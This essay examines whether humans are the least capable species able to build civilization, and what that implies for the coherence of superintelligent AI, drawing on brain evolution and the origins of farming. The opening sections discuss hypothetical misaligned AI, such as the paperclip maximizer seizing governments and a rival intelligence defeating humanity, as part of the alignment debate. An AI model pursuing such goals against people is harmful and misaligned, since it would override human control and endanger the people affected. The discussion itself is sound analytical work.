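# Humans as the least capable species able to build civilization, and what this means for extrapolation

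## The argument and its terms

Humans are the only species known to have developed farming, cities and machines. The *threshold claim* is that they did so with roughly the minimum capability required, so a slightly less able species would never have started. Some people who think about artificial intelligence (AI) add that this minimal capability may explain why humans hold conflicting goals, drift from one goal to another and spoil their own plans. If so, these failings are a poor guide to minds far above the threshold. This further step is the *threshold inference*, and it bears mainly on how AI systems much more capable than people would behave.

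Much of the worry about such systems concerns *misalignment*, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want. In one well-known scenario, the owner of a paperclip company tells a very powerful machine to maximize production, and it overthrows governments and covers the Earth in factories to make as many paperclips as possible. Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, objected in 2023 that this scenario requires not only intelligence but also supercoherence, his term for behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution. Humans, the most intelligent creatures we can observe, give little reason to expect that. He described them as "a hot mess of inconsistent, self-undermining, irrational behavior" whose objectives change over time. He proposed the hot mess theory, a general rule that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent.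 If he is right, the failures of a superintelligent machine would resemble industrial accidents more than a campaign against humanity.

Sohl-Dickstein had other grounds besides the human case. He observed that when the language models of the time misbehaved, they were almost never pursuing some other clear goal, and that small changes of wording or a different random seed could change what they did. He also argued that pursuing only one well-defined goal is a severe constraint on any system, and that the constraint should be harder for more complex systems to meet. A small survey of researchers' judgments supported his view. The threshold inference addresses only the human case, so someone could accept it in full and still agree with Sohl-Dickstein because of the language models or the argument from complexity.

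### The threshold claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known wording in *Science AMA series* (2014), a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He wrote that humans are probably nowhere near the most intelligent species that biology could produce. He called them "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and thought they hold that position only because they got there first.

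The 2009 blog post *The quantum leap intelligence problem* quotes an earlier version of the argument by the futurist writer Michael Anissimov, who compared *Homo sapiens* with its extinct relatives. He argued that most of these relatives existed for long enough to have developed farming and cities but were not intelligent enough to begin, while *Homo sapiens* was "just barely smart enough to do the trick". He likened the step to a self-replicating machine moving from 99.9% to 100% closure, where closure is the share of its own parts that the machine can make. Until it reaches 100%, the machine depends on an outside supplier and cannot multiply by itself. A tiny gain in ability thus has an enormous payoff, so the size of the payoff is not a measure of the ability. Anissimov thought that even Einstein's achievements look large only because human standards are low.

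The usual reason for believing the claim is that civilization develops much faster than species evolve (Technically Exists blog, 2018).

Bostrom's word "stupidest" suggests that individual intelligence is what counts. Other factors might matter as much, such as how well members of a species learn from one another, what their hands can do, and the crops and climates around them. Here, *civilization-building capability* means all the factors that matter, whatever they turn out to be.

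The claim also concerns starting a civilization rather than running one well. A species might have enough ability to start one but far too little to manage it. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, a 2012 post on LessWrong, a forum devoted to rationality and AI, reports a suggestion by the essayist Gwern that if a less intelligent humanity had been able to start a civilization, it would now face the same problems with less intelligence to solve them. It is therefore unsurprising that a civilization's builders find its problems hard, since a species that found them easy would probably have started earlier. The post doubts this explanation and attributes the timing to climate and diet instead.

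### From the threshold to incoherence

Gwern suggests that the threshold is connected to a human shortcoming, our difficulty with hard problems. This is different from incoherence, because a person can be too slow to solve a problem and still pursue it single-mindedly.

Anna Salamon (2010) came closer in *Humans are not automatically strategic*, another LessWrong post. She starts with an aspiring comedian who wants only to be the best comedian ever, and who prepares by watching reruns of an old Garfield cartoon. She argued that most people pursue their goals similarly. They do not automatically ask what they are trying to achieve, or how they would know if they had. They seldom test methods outside their habits, and they often fail to check whether they really want the goal. Her most basic explanation is that "humans are only just on the cusp of general intelligence". The part of the mind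 that reasons in words has developed further than the part that moves people to act, so a visitor can know that the glass floor of a tall building is safe and still be unable to stop feeling afraid. Salamon was writing for people who wanted to improve themselves, and she drew no conclusions about minds more capable than human ones.

No single author appears to have carried the reasoning all the way from the threshold to such minds. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows:

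1. Humans have roughly the minimum capability with which a species can start a technological civilization.
2. Minds near that minimum can be expected to be incoherent.
3. Minds far more capable than humans are not near that minimum.
4. So human incoherence is weak evidence about whether far more capable minds would be coherent.

Bostrom and Anissimov supply the first premise, and Salamon supplies a version of the second. The closest match to the last two steps is a comment in the LessWrong discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. The commenter expected coherence to appear only at fairly high levels of intelligence, certainly above that of the average person, and concluded that people can learn only so much about superintelligence by observing anything weaker. This conclusion is close to step 4, but the commenter did not mention civilization or how humans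 came to build one, and so did not offer the threshold as the reason.

Premise 3 is true by definition only if capability lies along one line. In that case, if humans stand near the minimum, anything far above humans is also far above the minimum. But civilization-building capability is a mixture of abilities, and an AI system might far exceed people at proving theorems while falling short of them at keeping a long project on course. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction from AI, itself expects weaker AI systems to be uneven in this way. MIRI's *The Problem* limits its prediction that AI systems will fall well outside the human range to strong systems. Whether an uneven system is "far above" the threshold has no single answer, since it could be far above in every respect except the ones that matter for coherence.

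MIRI thinks intelligence can go far above the threshold. Humanity appeared only recently, and MIRI argues that evolution has so far tried only a small part of the possible designs for a generally intelligent mind. Evolution also worked under constraints unrelated to thinking, such as the width of the birth canal, which limited brain size. *The Quantum leap intelligence problem* partly disagrees with MIRI. It accepts Anissimov's view that humans have only the bare minimum of intelligence for a civilization, but holds that the leap from animal to human happens once. After that leap, culture and trial and error account for most further progress, and cleverer beings would be faster and wittier, but humans could still understand them. If that is right, minds far above humans are possible, but they might resemble humans more than premise 3 suggests.

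### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Step 4 is a claim about evidence, and a modest one. It can be put in terms of probability. Suppose someone is unsure whether incoherence persists far above the human level or fades away there, and then takes human incoherence into account. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × (probability of human incoherence if incoherence persists) ÷ (probability of human incoherence if it fades)

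If premises 1 and 2 are true, humans would very likely be incoherent whether incoherence persists or fades as capability increases. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability is 0.95 if it persists and 0.90 if it fades. The ratio is then about 1.06, so observing human incoherence would move a person from 50% confidence that incoherence persists to 51%. Now suppose premise 2 is false, and that a species like humanity would have had only a 0.30 chance of being incoherent if incoherence fades with capability. The ratio rises to about 3.2, and the same person would move from 50% to 76%. Only the second probability differs between the two examples, so the weak conclusion depends on the claim that being near the minimum makes incoherence likely.

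The four steps do not show that far more capable minds *will* be coherent, a much stronger conclusion that is often drawn alongside this one. Someone who learns that a thermometer showing a low temperature is broken loses a reason to think the day is cold but gains no reason to think it is warm. Similarly, someone who sets the human case aside is left with whatever view the remaining evidence supports.

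People who hold the strong conclusion therefore need a separate argument, and several exist. MIRI argues that a task that takes months will run into unforeseen obstacles, and a system that loses track of its goal at each one will not finish. To succeed reliably, the system must keep finding new ways to pursue its objective, as the chess program Stockfish does when an opponent blocks its plan. MIRI considers solving problems over a long time horizon essentially the same as goal-directed behaviour, so it concludes that AI able to solve such problems will behave in a goal-directed way.

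Another argument, from the replies to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, is that developers train AI systems to get things done, which takes both intelligence and coherence. An intelligent but incoherent system would lose out to a more coherent one in the marketplace, and perhaps already in training. Sohl-Dickstein allows for a third route, in which sufficiently intelligent entities examine their own behaviour and use their intelligence to make themselves more coherent. He wonders whether people do something similar when they form organizations with a mission. He would treat it as a warning sign if AI systems became more coherent as they became more intelligent.

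None of these arguments involves the threshold, and each would be equally strong or weak if humans stood far above it. The threshold inference can remove an obstacle for their supporters, which is the fact that the most intelligent animals on Earth so often make basic mistakes.

### What coherence means

*Coherence* here is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one consistent set of goals and do not undermine each other. An agent can be a person, an animal, a company or a machine.

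One is to have circular preferences. Imagine a tenant choosing among three flats. She prefers the flat by the river to the one in the centre because it is quieter, the one in the centre to the one in the suburbs because the commute is shorter, and the one in the suburbs to the one by the river because the rent is lower. Each preference has a sensible reason behind it. Yet if she will pay £50 each time to exchange a flat for one she likes better, she can move from the suburbs to the centre, from the centre to the river and from the river back to the suburbs, and end where she began with £150 less. No utility function can describe her choices. A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options, and hers would have to satisfy

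u(river) > u(centre) > u(suburbs) > u(river),

which makes a number greater than itself.

A more familiar failure happens over time. Every January a man resolves to write a novel before work, buys a desk lamp and online lessons, and gives up in February. His preferences need not be circular at any one moment, but the plan he makes in January conflicts with what he wants six weeks later, when he abandons it. The pattern is incoherent, and not merely unlucky, because after a few years he has ample evidence that this kind of resolution does not hold and still does not change his approach.

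A person can have many goals and still pursue them coherently. An onlooker may struggle to find a single aim in the life of a woman who wants to bring up her children, sing in a choir and restore an old boat. But she is pursuing her goals coherently if she could not have more of one without giving up some of another. Changing goals is harder to judge. A lawyer who retrains as a nurse at thirty-five gives up years of study, but she may be responding sensibly to something she has learned about herself.

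These distinctions matter because people in the dispute sometimes blur them. When Sohl-Dickstein explained coherence to his survey's judges, he asked how well an entity's behaviour fits the pursuit of "a single fixed utility function", how well it matches a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. The woman with the boat might score badly with a judge who looks for a single purpose and well with one who looks for self-sabotage. The man with the novel is nearly the opposite case, because he has had one clear ambition for years and keeps wrecking it. Premise 2 of the threshold argument is interesting chiefly as a claim about people like him, since it would be unsurprising if creatures able to do many things came to want many things.

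### Relative and absolute coherence

One remaining ambiguity causes more trouble than the others. An observer can compare an agent with a better-organized version of itself, or ask how much the agent manages to organize at all.

*Relative coherence* is how well an agent's parts and actions work together, compared with how well those same parts and actions could. An infant can do perhaps five things, and it uses most of them quite efficiently to get fed and get to sleep. An adult has thousands of possible actions and misses many opportunities. Similarly, Google very likely had fewer people working at cross purposes when it had fewer than ten employees than it does now. Learning can also lower relative coherence. A student who crams a textbook can solve its exercises and is better at mathematics than before, but if she cannot see how the new theorems relate to the old ones, more of what she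 knows goes unused.

*Absolute coherence* is how much an agent can coordinate toward an outcome, regardless of how much it wastes. By this measure, an adult far surpasses an infant, as a giant company does a start-up.

A thought experiment from the LessWrong debates illustrates the difference. Suppose that orcas were starting to build a civilization and could choose their neighbour. A nematode, a worm with a few hundred neurons, can do little but wastes little of its ability. A human wastes much more, and the first AI system substantially smarter than humans might, for all anyone knows, waste more still. A ranking by relative coherence could thus put the worm at the top and the AI system at the bottom. The orcas should still prefer the worm to the human and the human to the AI system, because the danger to them depends on how much a neighbour can affect the sea they live in. Even a badly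 organized fishing fleet can empty a bay, which is far more harm than a worm could do.

One reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* rewrites the essay for amoebas. The amoebas consider themselves the smartest creatures they know of, find that they are still a mess, and conclude that an even smarter being, such as a human, would be too incoherent to threaten them. Yet people kill amoebas by the million with bleach and soap, usually without knowing they are there. Another commenter made the same point by arguing that a rival species would not have to be supercoherent to defeat humanity, because human levels of coherence would be enough. Readers who find these replies convincing have little need of the threshold inference when they judge the danger, because human incoherence would not reassure them even if it were an excellent guide to the incoherence of machines.

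For everyone else, the meaning of the numbered argument depends on which sense of coherence it uses. Salamon's complaint is about relative coherence, that people could pursue their goals far better than they do with the brains they already have. In the absolute sense, humans are the most coherent animals on the planet, as their roads and helicopters show, and a species that could not coordinate a great deal would never have started a civilization. So premise 2 could be true only in the relative sense.

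The strong conclusion, by contrast, is close to a truism in the absolute sense, since a mind that achieves far more than humans must be able to direct more effort toward an outcome. In the relative sense it is a real but uncertain prediction, because a mind could become vastly more capable and still waste the same share of its abilities, or a larger one. A defender who starts from people's broken resolutions and ends with a machine's power to achieve its goals has switched from the relative sense to the absolute one.

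## Why humans would be near the minimum

The threshold claim rests on civilization developing much faster than species evolve. Evolution usually needs hundreds of thousands of years to make a species much more capable, whereas people went from the first farms to computers in about 12,000. A species whose capability is slowly rising should therefore start building civilization soon after it becomes able to, and its capability should have changed little by the time its descendants ask how civilization arose.

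### Slow evolution and fast culture

*How intelligent are we?*, a short 2018 blog essay by Technically Exists, gives the plainest version of the argument. Rat-like animals took about 50 million years and major changes in brain structure to evolve brains like a chimpanzee's, while getting from there to human brains took about 5 million years and only minor structural changes. Such a gradual process was unlikely to reach its natural end just as people took up farming, so something else must explain why humans are as capable as they are. The proposed explanation is that civilization develops much faster than evolution can add capability. If a less capable ancestor could have started a civilization, it would have done so, and its descendants would have developed cities and science, and begun asking this same question, before evolution could make them much more capable.

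Similarly, someone who sees the first water trickle into the overflow of a slowly filling bath knows, without measuring, that the water has only just reached the hole.

Culture is fast because ideas can pass from one mind to another while genes stay as they are. According to Edge's *Infinite Stupidity*, this lets cultural complexity grow orders of magnitude faster than it could through genetic evolution. Yudkowsky (2013) calculated in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for MIRI, that a gene giving its carriers a 3% advantage needs about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. At 25 years per generation, that is almost 22,000 years, nearly twice as long as farming has existed. Adaptations that need several mutations can take longer still. If mutation B helps only animals that already carry mutation A, then A has to become common before selection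 can favour B. However, many small, independent improvements can spread at the same time.

Ancient DNA shows a lot of small-scale genetic change since farming began. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed genetic data from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They found hundreds of gene variants that natural selection had consistently made more common or rarer. They also tracked polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants to predict a trait in people today. The score for intelligence test results rose by about 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago, while the score for brain volume showed no trend.

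That rise is hard to interpret. Intelligence tests mean nothing in a society without writing, and the variants behind the rise overlap heavily with ones that reduce traits linked to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on something else. Taken at face value, the finding contradicts the idea that evolution has had no time to act since farming began. But it barely weakens the argument, which requires only that evolution has not moved humans far from where they started. A shift of less than one standard deviation in such a score is well within the variation among people alive today.

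### A model of takeoff

The argument assumes that a species starts building civilization "soon" after it becomes able to. A simple model shows how much the argument depends on whether that ability arrives suddenly or builds up over a very long time. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its parameters and real capability is not a single number.

Let x stand for a species' capability, which rises at a rate v. One unit of x is the amount that evolution adds in 100,000 years, so v is 1 unit per 100,000 years. The *takeoff hazard*, λ, is the chance per year that a species at a given level begins *takeoff*, the start of self-sustaining growth in technology and population. Suppose that the hazard rises exponentially with capability:

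λ(x) = λ0 · exp((x − x0)/s)

Here λ0 is the hazard at a reference level x0, and s determines how sharp the threshold is. Each time capability rises by s, the hazard grows by a factor of about 2.7. With s = 0.5, a rise of one unit multiplies the hazard by about 7.4.

A species climbing at speed v spends only a limited time at each level. Adding up the hazard over all the years it takes to reach x gives (s/v)·λ(x), and the chance that takeoff has happened by then is

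P(x) = 1 − exp(−(s/v)·λ(x)).

This chance is 5% when (s/v)·λ(x) equals 0.051 and 95% when that product equals 3.00. The hazard grows 2.7-fold each time capability rises by s, so the roughly 58-fold increase between those points takes a rise of 4.07·s. Takeoff therefore has a 90% chance of falling within a band of that width. With s = 0.5, the band is about 2 units wide, which corresponds to 200,000 years of evolution.

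In this version of the model, a species that has just taken off is very likely to be within about 2 units of the lowest level at which takeoff had any real chance. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* dates the split between humans and chimpanzees to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, which is 55 to 63 units at a constant rate of one unit per 100,000 years. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) begins its survey of the human line with a fossil from Chad that is about 7 million years old, which would make the distance 70 units. With either starting point, the 2-unit band is only about 3 to 4% of the distance. The 12,000 years since takeoff would add only another 0.12 units.

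Takeoff is most likely at the capability level where the hazard equals v/s, which here is 1 in 50,000 per year. At that level, the average wait for takeoff is 50,000 years, which is also the time evolution needs to raise capability by s. At higher levels, takeoff usually comes before evolution can raise capability much further.

If several species were approaching civilization at once, as Bostrom's remark about getting there first suggests, the expected level is a little lower. Tattersall and colleagues report that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*. If three lineages had become more capable in parallel, the combined hazard would have been three times as high, and the band would have moved down by s·ln 3, or about 0.55 units when s is 0.5.

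The result depends heavily on s, as the table shows.

| s | Increase in hazard per unit of capability | Width of the 90% band | Share of 60 units since the chimpanzee split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4-fold | 2.0 units | 3% |
| 2 | 1.6-fold | 8.1 units | 14% |
| 5 | 1.2-fold | 20 units | 34% |
| 10 | 1.1-fold | 41 units | 68% |

In the bottom row, takeoff could come almost anywhere in the last few million years of human evolution, and a species that had just taken off might be far more capable than others that could have done so with better luck. Calling humans "near the minimum" would then mean very little. Nobody can estimate s from a single takeoff, but Anissimov's comparison with a self-replicating machine is in effect an argument for a small s, because a machine that makes nearly all of its own parts still cannot multiply by itself. The value of s would be large if takeoff depended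 mainly on luck and surroundings, and cleverness only improved the odds.

The argument also weakens if capability had stopped rising. If it had levelled off where the yearly chance of developing civilization was 1 in 50,000, the species would have taken 50,000 years on average to develop it, at whatever level of capability evolution had left it. The energy that brains use or the difficulty of childbirth might have set that level, and neither is related to what farming requires.

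Even so, such a species would probably not be far above the minimum, since it would have had to evolve through the whole band without building a civilization. The exception is a species held back by something else, such as an ice-age climate that made farming impractical. It could have risen well past the minimum before conditions improved, so its long wait would not be evidence of low capability.

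### What brain growth can show

Fossils can partly show whether capability was still rising before farming, and the best long record is of skulls. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines 14 earlier studies covering 233 fossils from the past 3.2 million years. Brain volume grew by about 13 standard deviations over that period, but unevenly. It hardly changed until 2 million years ago, grew for half a million years, levelled off until about 700,000 years ago, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. Since then it has fallen slightly. A constant v is therefore a simplification, although brains were growing for most of the period leading up to farming, which matters most here.

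Gingerich's figures also suggest that evolution can be much faster than its long-run average. Over the whole period, brain volume grew by an average of only about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation, yet he estimates that it typically moved by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next. Most of these steps cancelled out. If they had all gone in the same direction, the entire increase would have taken fewer than 90 generations. Strong, steady selection for greater capability could therefore have changed people a great deal since farming began, but the ancient DNA from western Eurasia shows no change on that scale.

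Researchers disagree about how smoothly hominin brain size increased. Tattersall and colleagues describe the growth as extremely episodic, with most increases coinciding with the arrival of a new species. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 skulls using 1,000 possible family trees, and found instead that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in the more recent ones. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) also found that growth accelerated, and describes this as consistent with positive feedback.

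The threshold argument works best if Püschel and colleagues are right and capability rose gradually. If it rose in leaps, the last leap could have carried humans some way past the minimum.

The recent shrinkage in brain size raises a different problem. Tattersall and colleagues give a mean brain volume of 1,499 millilitres for 29 *Homo sapiens* skulls from the late Ice Age, against 1,330 for a sample of more than 500 modern people. If capability follows size, it may have been falling when civilization began. Tattersall and colleagues doubt that capability does follow size. They think people began to think in symbols, probably after inventing language, and that this gave better results with less brain tissue, so the largest brains became wasteful. If they are right, brain volume stopped being a good guide to capability in the period that matters most to the argument.

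Yudkowsky is cautious about what brain size can show even for the earlier period. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but he thinks most of the difference between the two species lies in algorithms, meaning how their brains process information. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a fourfold larger brain had been enough to turn an early hominin into a human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner. Still, human intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size, which is evidence against the view that every further gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

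He draws another conclusion from energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favor using less energy, and the brain would shrink. Hominin brains grew instead, so over most of that history, better thinking must have led to more surviving offspring, and more brain tissue must have led to better thinking. The fossils do not show how large either effect was.

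Yudkowsky suspects that this growth had ended by the most recent stretch of human evolution. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today, and the mothers of some people with unusually large heads survived childbirth, so the birth canal does not seem to be an absolute barrier. He infers that there has been no strong recent selection for larger brains. This only weakly supports the idea that capability had levelled off, because better algorithms can make a brain more capable without making it larger.

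A pause in brain growth also would not show that brains had reached the limits of thought, because natural selection favors intelligence only insofar as it leads to more descendants. Yudkowsky's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who is widely reputed to be the smartest person who ever lived and had one child.

### Room above the minimum

Technically Exists concludes that humans are probably well below the highest intelligence that physics allows, because the minimum intelligence needed for civilization is unlikely to also be the maximum possible. That is a reasonable guess, but the threshold claim does not show how large the gap is. The hazard model, for example, would give the same results whether capability could rise by another 5 units or another 5,000.

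Humans could in principle be near both the minimum intelligence needed for civilization and the maximum possible. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a fictional "General Intelligence Theorem" states that any mind at the human level can think anything thinkable. It was probably inspired by the computer science principle that any computer able to imitate a universal machine can run any program another computer can. Yudkowsky objects that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. Given endless time and paper, someone who could never grasp linear algebra might simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra.

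He takes more seriously another argument that there is limited room above human intelligence. Humans differ from chimpanzees partly because humans are far more numerous and can pass on knowledge through language. A species can gain the ability to accumulate knowledge only once. If that gain explains most of the human lead over chimpanzees, a cleverer mind might not pull ahead of humans by nearly as much.

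Yudkowsky accepts that humans have crossed thresholds of this kind. He is less willing to believe that such a young species is already 99% of the way over one, rather than 10% or 0.03%, and he suspects that more lie ahead. Humans cannot add hardware to their brains, rewrite their own code or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. Computers already do some of this, so these abilities are possible. It is harder to judge how much more capable they would make a mind, and that does not depend on where humans stand relative to the threshold.

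### Limits on brains and on machines

Physics gives some idea of how much more capable biological brains could become. Neuroscientists interviewed for Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) described several obstacles to making them larger or faster.

Energy is the most obvious constraint on brain size. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest, and 65% in newborns. Much of this energy is used to send signals between neurons. Larger-brained species tend to have bigger neurons that are farther apart, so the fibres that connect them (axons) have to be longer. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and increases its speed by only about 40%.

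Primates partly avoid this problem because most of their neurons stay small as their brains grow. Humans fit about 100 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent with that many would need a 45-kilogram brain.

Shrinking neurons helps only up to a point, because smaller ones are noisier. Neurons produce their signals with tiny valves that heat can open by accident. A thick axon has enough valves for the errors to average out, but at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already misfire about six times per second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times per second. Simon Laughlin, a theoretical neuroscientist at Cambridge, concluded that the wiring of the cortex is close to the physical limit. But he doubted that there is a hard ceiling on what brains can do, and expected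 diminishing returns.

Evolution also has to build on existing parts. Gerhard Roth of the University of Bremen pointed out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals use the same basic circuit arrangement for tasks such as vision and navigation, although their brains look very different. Since such distant lineages evolved the same arrangement, there may be little left to improve. Humans could therefore be close to the minimum for starting a civilization and also fairly close to the best that neurons can do.

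Machines avoid some of these limits. They do not have to fit through a birth canal or run on the energy a body can get from food, and a computer can fill a warehouse. But energy still costs money and using it produces heat, and transistors face the same trade-off between noise and energy as neurons. In 2011, transistors of about 10 nanometres were expected to behave unpredictably, depending on whether a single atom of boron was present. However, when engineers can't improve a design any further, they can replace it with an entirely different one, which evolution cannot do.

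The largest difference may be speed. Transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times per second. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assumes that it takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one signal from a neuron. On that assumption, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. It would also need no sleep and could copy itself.

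This calculation covers only the parts, and fast parts do not guarantee good thinking. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2013 that he did not expect hardware speed to be a key ongoing factor in how quickly AI systems improve themselves. Some work also requires waiting for equipment or outside events. He remarked that astronomers who thought twice as fast would probably just be twice as frustrated about their share of telescope time.

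Wiring is the limit that matters most for coherence. Neurons in a larger brain cannot all stay equally well connected, so the brain divides into specialized regions with few long-distance links. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, saw this division as a way of coping with size rather than a sign of greater intelligence.

A very large machine might have to divide for the same reason. Yudkowsky describes two extreme scenarios. In one, AI systems lack the internal bandwidth to stay unified, so they split into parts that have their own local goals and coordinate poorly. In the other, a clean design lets a system spread across more and more hardware while pursuing the same overall goals. If the first scenario is closer to the truth, size causes some incoherence, and a mind far above the human threshold could also be incoherent.

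## What the timing of farming shows

People began farming separately in many parts of the world, all of them after the last glacial period, a long cold stretch from about 115,000 to 12,000 years ago. This does not fit a simple account in which people took up farming as soon as evolution made them able to, and the first farms therefore show when humans crossed the threshold.

### Many separate beginnings

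People domesticated plants or animals independently in at least eleven regions, and possibly in several more, according to *Let's go fishing*, a 2021 study of how small societies get their food. The oldest cereals that differ physically from their wild ancestors are 12,000 to 11,000 years old. By then, rising seas had covered the land that once joined Siberia to Alaska, so the idea of farming could hardly have spread from the Near East, where people grew wheat and barley, to Mexico, where people began to grow squash and later maize.

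A rise in intelligence is a poor explanation for this pattern. A useful new gene variant normally starts in one population and spreads as people interbreed, and these populations were too far apart for that. Each might have evolved to the same level independently, but they were unlikely to all do so within the same few thousand years. Even with the fairly sharp threshold in the hazard model, the likely dates for takeoff cover about 200,000 years. The end of the glacial period is a better candidate because it affected the whole planet at once.

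Critics of the threshold claim go further and argue that humans may have been well above the minimum by the time the climate improved. People had lived in the Near East for at least 40,000 years before anyone farmed there, apparently with much the same minds, so they could probably have farmed much earlier. There is also no obvious reason why the evolutionary pressures that made people clever should have stopped at exactly the level that farming requires.

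Farming began more gradually than a list of dates suggests. People were already tending wild cereals in the late glacial period. *Resilience at the Transition to Agriculture*, a study of an early settlement in Iran, reports that domestication in the Near East took up to 2,000 years and did not begin in a single place. *Macro-Process of Past Plant Subsistence from the Upper Paleolithic to Middle Neolithic*, which covers some 30,000 years of plant remains, reports that rice and millet became the main foods in China only 6,000 to 5,000 years ago. Some regions took up farming thousands of years later than others. But people in all of them were foraging 20,000 years ago, and a delay of a few thousand years is short compared with the time people had already spent foraging.

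### Why the glacial climate prevented farming

The best-known climate explanation comes from Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* The Pleistocene was an epoch of repeated glacial periods, and the warmer Holocene followed about 11,600 years ago. They argued that farming was impossible during the last glacial period and, in the long run, unavoidable after it.

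The main difficulty was the unstable climate, not the cold. Greenland ice shows that the glacial climate shifted between warmer and colder states, sometimes within a decade or two. Off the coast of California, the temperature of the sea varied by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Weather still destroys perhaps 10% of a country's crops, and Richerson and colleagues thought that the floods and droughts people now expect once a century might have come once a decade. A crop failure is a much greater loss to farmers who have spent generations learning to live on that crop than to foragers, who can turn to another plant.

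Plants also had less carbon dioxide during the last glacial period, when the air contained about 190 parts per million, compared with about 250 when the Holocene began. At the lower level, wild cereals had close to the minimum they need for photosynthesis, and growing them offered little advantage over foraging, according to *Uncooling the planet* (2025).

This explanation works only if farming develops too slowly for people to complete the process between one climate swing and the next, but fast enough that they would have done so during tens of thousands of glacial years without those swings. The Holocene record fits, since the process usually took thousands of years.

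The history of the Natufians, who lived at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, is close to a test of whether climate or a shortage of carbon dioxide delayed farming. From about 14,500 years ago, during a warm spell, they lived in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. When the cold returned for more than a thousand years, a period called the Younger Dryas, they went back to a wandering life. Warm and stable conditions resumed about 11,600 years ago, and their successors began to domesticate the same plants. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout the Younger Dryas, so a shortage of it cannot explain why the Natufians left village life, but the unstable climate probably does.

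Even established farmers remained vulnerable. In *Synchronous Environmental and Cultural Change in the Emergence of Agricultural Economies*, Borrell, Junno and Barceló (2015) found a sharp break in the early farming cultures of the northern Levant about 10,000 years ago, during a short period of climatic instability.

Some evidence also suggests that people had the skills for farming before the climate allowed them to grow crops. They domesticated the wolf at least 15,000 years ago, during the glacial period. *Unlocking the origins and biology of domestic animals using ancient DNA* distinguishes human domestication from the fungus gardens of leafcutter ants because people had to plan and to understand how another species behaves and reproduces. If that is right, people already had this understanding during the glacial period. Dogs are weak evidence, however, because wolves may have largely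 domesticated themselves by coming to camps for scraps.

Climate does not explain everything. In most of western North America and in Australia, people kept hunting and gathering until Europeans arrived, often on land that looks well suited to crops. There is no need to suppose that they were less capable than farmers elsewhere, since local plants, social customs and chance can evidently delay farming for 10,000 years among people who are fully able to do it. *Let's go fishing* reports no consensus on the causes, and some studies, such as *From Pleistocene to Holocene*, give more weight to growing populations and large settled communities. This variety is a problem for the threshold claim, because the more takeoff depends on circumstances, the less we can infer about ability from its date.

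### How much the wait could have added

The critics are probably right about what set off farming, but humans could still have been close to the minimum when it began, because the glacial period was short compared with human evolution. It lasted about 103,000 years, which in the hazard model adds about 1 unit of capability, out of some 60 since the split from chimpanzees. Even if humans kept evolving past the level farming requires, they had little time to get far beyond it.

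That estimate assumes that evolution continued at its average pace. A burst of strong selection during the glacial period could have added more, but there is no sign of one in brain volume. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, found no trend in the brain size of *Homo sapiens* over the past 300,000 years. Their critics, who think that brains have shrunk since the glacial period, agree that brain size had no steady trend during it. Gingerich did find growth up to about the start of farming, but in a record that covers several species.

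The same flat record is a problem for the threshold claim. If capability had stopped rising long before the glacial period, people should have been able to farm before it began, when the climate was warm.

### The missed interglacial

The Holocene is an interglacial, a warm period between glacial periods. The previous interglacial lasted from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* already existed then, but archaeologists have found no farms from that time, and none of the tools that people use when they depend heavily on plants.

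Richerson and colleagues thought it very likely that the people of the last interglacial were not yet capable of developing farming, either mentally or culturally. Some of them had modern skeletons, but their behaviour was still archaic. If Richerson and colleagues are right, the absence of farming in that interglacial is the best archaeological evidence for the threshold claim. Humans would have been below the threshold 120,000 years ago and above it 12,000 years ago, so they would have had little time to rise far above it.

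Changes in the shape of the brain give this explanation some support. Human brains were within today's range of sizes by 300,000 years ago, but they reached today's range of shapes only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, according to *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*. The brain's organization was therefore still changing after the last interglacial ended, though nobody has shown that the change made people better at planning a harvest.

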